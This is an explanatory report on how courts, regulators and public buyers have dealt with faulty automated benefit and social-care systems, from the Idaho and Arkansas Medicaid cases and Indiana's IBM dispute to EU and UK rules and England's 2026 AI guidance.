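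In August 2024, after a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The disability law applied because the faults had shut out people who qualified through disability-related eligibility groups. The state argued that its software, TEDS, was designed to check every group, and blamed wrong results on bad data, staff mistakes and other defects. Crenshaw responded that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers".

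The plaintiffs lost on several points. The judge excluded their expert on disability access, who had read thousands of pages but had not examined a random sample of cases and seemed to have relied on sources the plaintiffs picked. A charity that collects cases for a lawsuit should record how it chose them. Its lawyers can also ask the court to order the agency to produce a random sample of its files.

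The ruling decided only that TennCare was liable. The court then ordered the two sides to mediate, with a hearing on the remedy if mediation failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. TennCare could still appeal.

### The data behind Idaho's disability budgets

The Idaho agency that called its benefits formula a trade secret runs a Medicaid program for adults with developmental disabilities. The program pays for care that lets them live in the community instead of an institution. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a budget tool used them to calculate a dollar amount. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other needs.

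Participants sued after the state cut budgets in 2011. The court blocked the cuts, restoring about $30 million a year, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The lawsuit also forced the state to reveal how it built the tool. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) describes what happened to the data.

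| Stage | Participant records left |
|---|---|
| Original data from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After the state discarded plainly wrong records | About 2,200 |
| After it removed those whose ID numbers matched nothing | About 1,570 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One record listed a budget of $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when the missing people differ from the rest, and one region of Idaho was substantially underrepresented.

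State officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for up to 10% or 15% of participants, but they had never counted how many. A manager testified that the agency had stopped its planned testing during the lawsuit on legal advice. Before the state abolished manual reviews, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, though that figure may overstate the problem if people with low budgets were more likely to get a review.

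In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violates due process. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans:

- to improve the tool and test it regularly
- to define the "health and safety" standard that people had to meet to get a higher budget
- to find each person a capable helper before confirming a cut
- to let people use the assessment's scoring booklet in an appeal.

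A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a scoring mistake without the booklet. Its publisher had objected that copying would hurt sales and let people prepare their answers. Winmill suggested disclosing only the necessary pages, under an order restricting their use. He also rejected the state's notice of budget cuts because an assessor could tick a box to confirm that a person had improved without explaining how she knew. In June, the US District Court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) required the state to release the budget data and methods unredacted, except for details that identify people or that the law protects.

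Replacing the tool has taken much longer. In January 2017 the court approved a settlement that aimed for a new tool within two years. The state chose the SIS-A assessment, whose publisher would not let clients see its manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, so the state had to start again.

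In March 2025, Winmill found the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. He ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring but acknowledged that the state had made serious efforts (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). After 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising such settlements. Idaho was still choosing a new assessment that September, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

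Participants have still gained a lot. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that until the new system is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, and Medicaid pays for a trained helper if they appeal. It seems that nobody in Idaho thought to ask, before the state bought its assessment, whether clients could see the manual and the scoring. Other agencies can avoid the second delay by asking this before they buy.

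### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The program served about 8,800 people (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). Those who sued alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017).

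The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation uncovered two coding errors. A software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, which led it to miscalculate the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few.

The plaintiffs won on the narrower ground that the state had not given the public enough notice before adopting the rule that allowed the algorithm, so people had no fair chance to comment on it. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in November 2017, and in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred its use until the state had adopted the rule properly.

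But the state got an emergency rule approved within the week and kept using the algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the agency in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding 5-2 in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state could not simply return to the old method either, because a federal Medicaid official had told it that nurses' discretion was too subjective and that the program's federal approval did not allow it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette).

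A challenge to procedure can stop a system quickly, and it costs less than proving the system is wrong. But the agency may be able to correct the procedure and resume using the system, so advocates need to use the pause to press for changes to the algorithm itself.

### Who decides, and what stays secret, in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One exception is when a law authorizes the decision and protects the person's interests.

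In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument similar to one a vendor might make: that it only supplies a score and the agency makes the decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

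The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office that pays a vendor for risk scores. If staff open an investigation in 97 of every 100 cases that the tool flags, a client can argue that the score is the real decision, even though an employee signs each decision. The court set no percentage threshold, so much will depend on how staff use the score. Either side could use the office's record of overrides as the obvious evidence.

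The court addressed trade secrets more fully in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, much as the rewritten notice does with the age at which a disability began.

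A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A buyer in the EU should therefore be wary of promising a vendor complete secrecy in a contract, because the buyer may be unable to keep that promise.

### The UK's changed rules

The UK kept the EU's rule on automated decisions after Brexit, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. Organizations may now let software alone make many significant decisions, as long as they tell people about those decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result.

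The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including data on health, ethnicity and religion. Software alone may make such a decision only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. This exception is important in social care because decisions about an older person's care or a disability benefit almost always use health data.

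Both sets of rules depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. A council officer who approves 60 automated refusals an hour spends one minute on each, and it would be hard to defend that as meaningful involvement. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but don't have to follow them.

A client can also ask for a copy of the data an organization holds about him. In the UK and the EU this is normally free, and the organization usually has a month to answer. The copy is often the quickest way to find a wrong income figure or an AI-drafted note of something he never said. The appeal deadline may come before the reply, so it is safer to appeal without waiting.

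### From a defect notice to leaving the vendor

Correcting a decision about a client is separate from getting the vendor to repair the tool or pay for the damage, and the order of the steps matters.

| Step | What the buyer does | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Defect notice | Sends the vendor the clause it has broken, dates, examples, the tool's version and a deadline | Complaining only by phone, which leaves no proof |
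| Repair plan | Agrees on a date and a test that the buyer will run itself | Accepting the vendor's word that it has fixed the fault |
| Withheld payment | Holds back the disputed amount and pays the rest | Withholding money the contract doesn't allow it to, which may put the buyer in breach |
| Suspension | Stops using the faulty part and switches to the fallback | Waiting for the vendor to agree while clients are at risk |
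| Exit | Collects its records, then ends the contract on a stated ground | Losing access to the records on the day the contract ends |

If the fault endangers clients, the buyer should suspend the tool first and send the notice the same day. It should also keep paying for any part it still needs until it has a replacement, since a vendor may cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

The ground on which a buyer ends a contract can make a large difference to what it recovers or owes. If it leaves because of the vendor's failure, it may be able to claim damages, but it must prove the failure. If the contract also allows it to leave without giving a reason, it may owe a fee but avoids a dispute over fault. For a small charity, leaving without giving a reason is nearly always the better choice. Four hours of a lawyer's advice at £300 an hour would cost £1,200, the most the charity could win under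 the liability cap in the earlier example. The charity can ask for a refund in writing, cancel at the next renewal, and consider using the small claims process, which in England and Wales covers most disputes up to £10,000 and doesn't require a lawyer.

### Indiana's dispute with IBM

Even a state with good lawyers can spend years on such a dispute. In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, to run much of its welfare eligibility process. Call centers and electronic files replaced many face-to-face meetings with caseworkers. Applicants complained of lost documents, long delays and wrongful denials. In 2009, the state asked IBM for a plan to correct the problems, and it ended the contract that October.

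| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Indiana sued for the $437 million it had paid. IBM sued for about $100 million in fees and equipment |
| 2012 | The trial judge found no material breach and awarded IBM about $52 million |
| 2016 | The Indiana Supreme Court found that IBM had materially breached the contract, and sent the case back to set damages |
| 2017 | A new trial judge awarded the state $128 million, or about $78 million after subtracting what it owed IBM |
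| 2019 | The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award |

After nine years in court, the state had won about 18% of what it originally asked for, before interest and lawyers' fees. The award covered the state's own losses but not the losses of families who had gone without benefits.

The case depended largely on whether IBM's failures were serious enough to count as a material breach of the contract as a whole. The trial judge weighed them against the parts of the system that had worked. The supreme court gave more weight to the contract's main purpose, which was getting benefits to people who needed them. A contract can reduce this uncertainty by specifying what level of performance allows the buyer to leave, for instance if the vendor decides fewer than 90% of applications on time for three months in a row.

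Clients had to bring their own case over the state's notices. Some notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason for a denial but didn't identify the missing document. In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that such notices violated due process.

### Complaints to regulators

A complaint to a regulator is free and doesn't require a lawyer. But the regulator can decide not to act, and the complaint usually doesn't extend the deadline for an appeal, so a client should file both.

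| Problem | Where to complain | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| An English council or care provider handled a case badly | Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, normally within 12 months and after complaining to the organization | Recommend an apology, a payment or a change in practice |
| An organization in the UK or EU misused personal data or refused an explanation | The national data protection regulator | Order a correction, or impose a fine |
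| A US health or benefits program discriminated, for instance by disability | Office for Civil Rights at the US health department, normally within 180 days | Investigate and seek changes |
| A vendor in the US misled buyers or treated consumers unfairly | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | Investigate and sue, but seldom settle one person's case |

In the UK, people can now complain first to the organization that holds their data. Since June 2026, the organization has had to make complaining easy, for instance with an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

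In January 2024, three advocacy groups filed a consumer-protection complaint against Deloitte with the FTC: the National Health Law Program, which works for people with low incomes; the Electronic Privacy Information Center; and Upturn, a technology justice group. The National Health Law Program's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that a faulty eligibility system developed by Deloitte harmed hundreds of thousands of people on Medicaid in Texas.

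The FTC complaint accuses Deloitte, rather than the state agency that hired it, of "unfair and deceptive trade practices". It also argues that the same errors kept appearing in several states, which a client's appeal in one state could hardly establish. Deloitte rejected the complaint and said it was proud of its work, according to Axios' *Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges* (2024).

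ArcaMax's *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the complaint. The three groups sent more evidence that October. The National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint* (2024) page lists both filings but no outcome. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated, but the complaint has produced no public remedy.

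A small charity's complaint is more useful if it is short and specific. Three cases with the same fault, each documented with the notice, the correct data and the date, give an investigator something to check. The charity needs the clients' permission to share their details. It should ask for a particular action, such as a review of every denial that used the same rule, and send a copy of the complaint to the agency, which may act before the regulator does.

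## Sharing oversight with other buyers, funders and regulators

Few small organizations could carry out every check described so far, but many checks give the same answer for every customer. If 40 charities use the same AI note-taker, one person can find out for all of them whether the vendor trains models on clients' words. Buyers often do this work separately. In slides for the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), Smith describes "duplicative spend" by councils each examining similar transcription tools.

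| Task | Who could do it once for many buyers | What each organization still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data terms and security documents | A buying group, or a council for the charities it funds | Check that its own licence and settings match |
| Testing the tool on ordinary cases | A group of users, or a public body | Test its own hardest cases |
| Comparing errors between groups of clients | A university or a national body | Watch for clients the tool handles badly |
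| Auditing a risk score or an eligibility system | A public auditor or a regulator | Decide whether to keep the tool |
| Checking drafts, pausing the tool, correcting records | Nobody else | All of it |

A small charity is the least able to compare groups of clients by itself. At 40 notes a month, it would take 13 months to write the roughly 260 notes per group needed in the earlier example, even if its clients were split evenly between the two groups.

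### Buying and testing together

Organizations that buy jointly can share the work that doesn't shrink with the size of the customer. The small charity in the earlier example gained only half an hour a month from its note-taker, largely because managing the contract took 8 hours. Suppose five such charities share one contract, and one of them spends 10 hours a month managing it. Each charity's share of that time is 2 hours, and its monthly gain rises to about 6.5 hours.

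Most US state AI contracts go through NASPO ValuePoint, a joint buying program. But a buying group can be hard to leave, so each member should keep the right to stop using a shared tool, in case it works well for the others but badly for that member's clients.

Charities that use the same product can pool their monitoring results even if they bought the product separately. Ten charities that each check five notes a month have 50 to pool, enough for the alarm rule described earlier. The pooled count will help catch a bad update that affects everyone, but it can hide a problem at one charity. If errors at one of the ten rose from 4% to 30% of notes, the pooled rate would rise only to 6.6%, so each charity also has to check its own results.

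Sharing tests saves even more time. The 60-case test takes two workers a combined 30 hours, so 22 councils testing the same tool separately would spend 660 hours. If one council ran the full test and the other 21 each tried only 20 hard cases of their own, the total would be 240 hours.

Researchers sometimes produce results that every buyer can use. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) describes a study of AI summaries of long-term care records from one English council. Some models consistently played down women's health needs, and summaries about men were much more likely to contain words such as "disabled" and "complex". A buyer can ask its vendor which model the product uses and whether anyone has repeated this test on it. Because a vendor can adjust its product to pass published test cases, a group of buyers can keep half of its test cases private and replace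 some every year.

### Practice groups, registers and funders

The Social Care Institute for Excellence now holds quarterly "AI Practice Surgeries", where English councils compare problems and pass unresolved ones to the Department of Health and Social Care, which pays for the program. Fifty-four people attended the first, on August 5, 2026, which focused on consent. Councils wanted to know when they need a person's explicit consent to use AI and when they can rely on their statutory duties instead. According to Lacey, they also asked what a "human in the loop" should do in a busy office.

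About 150 English councils provide adult social care, so most had nobody at that first session. Participants said getting help sometimes depended on personal relationships or chance connections. A practice group also can't make a vendor answer or a council change course. These sessions are for councils, not the charities they fund.

Anyone with an internet connection can read a public register. The UK has a standard format for entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government departments but not for councils. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants councils to be required to use it for their AI note-takers. Entries are free to read and can save a small charity several questions to the vendor, but they contain only what the agency knows or believes. Newcastle's entry repeats the vendor's accuracy figure, and Amsterdam's described Smart Check as better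 than caseworkers before the pilot found otherwise.

Funders already pay for some oversight. The Nuffield Foundation funds the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose interviews with social workers are useful to every council with an AI note-taking tool. Such research seldom covers the exact product a charity uses, and it may come out after the charity has signed a contract. A charity can also ask its own funder to pay for checking. In the earlier example, training, sampling and contract work took the small charity nearly 13 hours a month. At £25 an hour, that adds about £3,800 a year to the cost of the tool, which a grant for the licence alone would not cover.

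A funder that supports twenty charities using the same tool could pay one person to examine it for all of them. But a funder that promoted the tool may not want to hear that it failed. A charity should make sure it can stop using the tool without repaying the grant.

Councils that commission care from charities could help in the same way. In the Care England survey, time and affordability were among the obstacles to using AI. Lepone writes that the resulting report called for more funding for training and a more supportive approach from regulators and commissioners.

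### Building a note-taker in the public sector

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a note-taker, Minute, and offered it free to councils in 2025. Fifty-two applied, the incubator chose 25, and 22 took part. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that more than 400 people used it, with infrastructure costing under £3 per user a month. Half of that cost is fixed, so with 1,000 users it would fall from £3 to about £2.10 each. These figures leave out the staff who built the tool and the two advisers who supported the councils.

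The councils shared their paperwork as well as the tool. Wokingham, which had tried Minute early, gave the others its data protection and equality assessments to adapt. Dorset contributed a map of its approval process. In the survey afterward, 81% of councils found the shared approach very or extremely helpful for governance and preparing to use the tool.

Minute was also unfinished. It had not yet had the usual security testing, and councils reported problems with recording and audio playback. Some staff lacked basic digital skills, and one council said some "didn't know what a 'browser' was". Users reported large time savings, but those reports, like the ones for commercial products, don't measure errors in the notes.

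None of the 22 councils wanted a commercial company to host Minute in future, and 41% preferred central government to host it. The government published the code in October 2025, so a council could run its own copy, but several said they lacked the skills to do so.

MHCLG is developing Minute's successor, Local Transcribe, with five councils, starting with housing officers. In *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), MHCLG promises continuous automated tests of the tool's transcripts and summaries, including for bias. Few councils could afford such testing on their own. MHCLG hopes to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of March 2027 and to open the tool to other English councils from spring 2027 at the earliest. The plan doesn't mention charities. MHCLG also aims to move away from periodic manual reviews, which is risky because automated tests may miss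 omissions that a caseworker would notice. Because MHCLG both builds and tests the tool, councils should ask it to publish the results.

### England's new guidance on AI in social care

On November 20, 2026, the two departments responsible for social care in England published joint guidance on AI for children's and adults' services. The Department for Education page describes it as mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organizations that provide social care. The principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and there is a separate quick guide for practitioners. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said of AI that organizations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Her statement is useful to social workers whose employers hold them responsible for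 tools they didn't choose.

The guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties, but councils and charities must still follow data protection and equality law. Care providers also have a shorter guide, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (September 2026). It says a staff member must review any care plan written with AI, and warns that there is limited evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalized plans.

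The government is also promoting the tools it gives guidance on. When it announced the November guidance, it said that AI "will slash administrative burden" and repeated the Swindon time savings. A council can use the guidance to organize its checks, but it still needs separate evidence about the product.

In April 2026, 60 councils told MHCLG that there were no clear minimum expectations on ethics, and that the existing guidance was confusing and too general for everyday decisions. In response, MHCLG's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) sets out a grant to the Local Government Association for a new AI playbook, a larger network for councils, and a standard template for assessing any AI tool. The template could help most, because councils in the Minute pilot often asked the same questions in different words.

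The Local Government Association's evaluation toolkit has the narrower purpose of helping council officers design their own evaluations. The association's tender scheduled the work for January to March 2026, with a possible extension to July. The £25,000 budget comes to about £80 for each of England's councils, which makes the toolkit a cheap way to share a method, but each council still has to pay staff to carry out the evaluation.

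The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has also promised guidance on buying AI. Lepper (2026), in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*, reports that the guidance will cover data protection checks on ready-made cloud tools, for public bodies and small and medium-sized businesses. LOTI's *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies* introduces a buying guide that the regulator, the Local Government Association and two other bodies have already produced for councils.

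Guides don't tell a buyer which products work. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a What Works Centre for AI in Public Services, which would collect and combine lessons from pilots and evaluations. The centre could also help the government. *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), a government call for evidence, says the government has "limited information" on how such technology is used in practice.

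However, a centre could combine only what councils had measured, and so far they have mostly measured time. It would do more good if it also funded counts of errors and harm to clients. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports limited evidence that current ways of checking AI are effective. A centre could test these checks too, starting with the staff review steps that nobody has yet tested individually.

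### Legal duties and their dates

| Law | Main duty relevant to social services | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | No social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Oversight, logs, notice to people affected, impact assessment | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest them | In force since February 2026 |
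| Colorado SB 26-189 | Disclosure, correction of data, human review in some cases | Due on January 1, 2027 |
| New York LOADinG Act | An inventory of the state's AI systems | Signed in December 2024, narrowed in 2025 |

The EU's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether someone gets, keeps or must repay essential public benefits. A charity that assesses claims for an agency could therefore be covered. An organization using such a system will have to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. It will also have to watch for problems, report serious incidents, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make a decision about them. Public authorities will also have to register their use in an EU database.

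Public bodies and private organizations that provide public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. It must also describe the human oversight and what the organization will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A small organization may be able to rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, including one by the vendor.

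The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, had taken effect and postponed these duties. Even after December 2027, they will not cover some of the systems that have done the most harm. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, as many eligibility systems do. An AI note-taker that only records and summarizes a visit will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

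On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law covering automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. These include decisions about housing, health care and "essential government services", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

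Colorado's amended AI law will let people who receive an unfavorable decision correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But EPIC's *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* points out that the law exempts many organizations likely to use AI decision tools. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so clients can't sue under it. An agency or charity in Colorado should get advice on whether it is exempt and read the attorney general's rules, which are due before the law takes effect.

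New York's LOADinG Act began as a bill to stop state agencies from using automated systems in benefits decisions without human review. Amendments in early 2025 narrowed most of it to software for employment decisions but kept the inventory. Many summaries still describe the original bill, so a benefits adviser should read the amended text before citing the Act.

### Should buyers do a regulator's work?

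Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that procurement "can and should be a key lever" for making councils' AI safe, effective and fair. A buyer can act before a tool harms anyone and can set terms that suit its own clients. The institute examined 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and found them unclear on points such as how to apply fairness and define public benefit. Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI* reports that the Local Government Association broadly agreed and said councils could help keep a few global companies from dominating the market further.

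Lyu and colleagues see a danger in relying on buyers. They say the UK regulates AI largely where people use it, which leaves councils, schools and care providers to manage the risks. One interviewee said "doing best practice is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". Others described a mismatch between who is formally responsible for an AI tool and who has the power to change it.

Procurement works best for a large buyer with other products to choose from. It doesn't cover free tools that nobody formally bought, and if one council turns down a faulty product, the vendor can still sell it to another. A regulator can require the vendor to fix the product for every customer at once. But regulators are slow. The complaint against Deloitte has produced no public remedy in nearly three years, and the EU has postponed its main requirements, so small buyers can't just wait for regulators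 to act.

It makes more sense for vendors and buyers to divide the work of evaluating a product. The vendor should have to show a regulator or a public testing body that its product works in general, because it knows the product and can spread the cost over all its customers. The buyer should decide whether the product suits its own clients. Until a rule requires vendors to provide this general evidence, buyers can jointly ask for it, and a vendor will find them harder to ignore than one charity with ten licences.

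### Do heavy duties shut out small charities?

Legal checks can keep a useful tool from people who need it. In the Minute pilot, only 14% of councils completed their internal approvals in under two weeks, and 41% took more than a month. Three of the 25 chosen councils dropped out, most often for lack of staff time, and a charity with four caseworkers might not start the process at all. The government reports that Swindon's note-taker has particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English, so these staff lose the most when approval is delayed.

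Delay can also make practice less safe. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that staff paste sensitive information about children into public chatbots when there is no approved tool, and one called "not doing it" the biggest risk.

Colorado's legislators evidently accepted part of this argument. According to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), many critics considered the duties in the state's 2024 law unworkable. The narrower replacement passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

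One reply is that much of the burden comes from duplication. Many councils in the Minute pilot had been writing their assessments from scratch, and sharing templates helped them. Another is that unclear duties may deter small organizations more than heavy duties do, as the Care England survey suggests.

Moving duties to vendors would help, but they would probably raise their prices. Small vendors might also leave the market, which would strengthen the largest companies. Exempting small charities altogether would be worse, because dangerous advice from a chatbot can harm a client just as much when the charity running it is small.

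Both sides have little evidence. The pilot's delays occurred while councils were testing an unfinished product, rather than when charities were buying a finished one, and we can't tell from them how many approvals caught a real problem. Duties should therefore depend on what a tool does to clients, and a small charity should have to provide only what it alone can know, such as who its clients are and who would notice a mistake.
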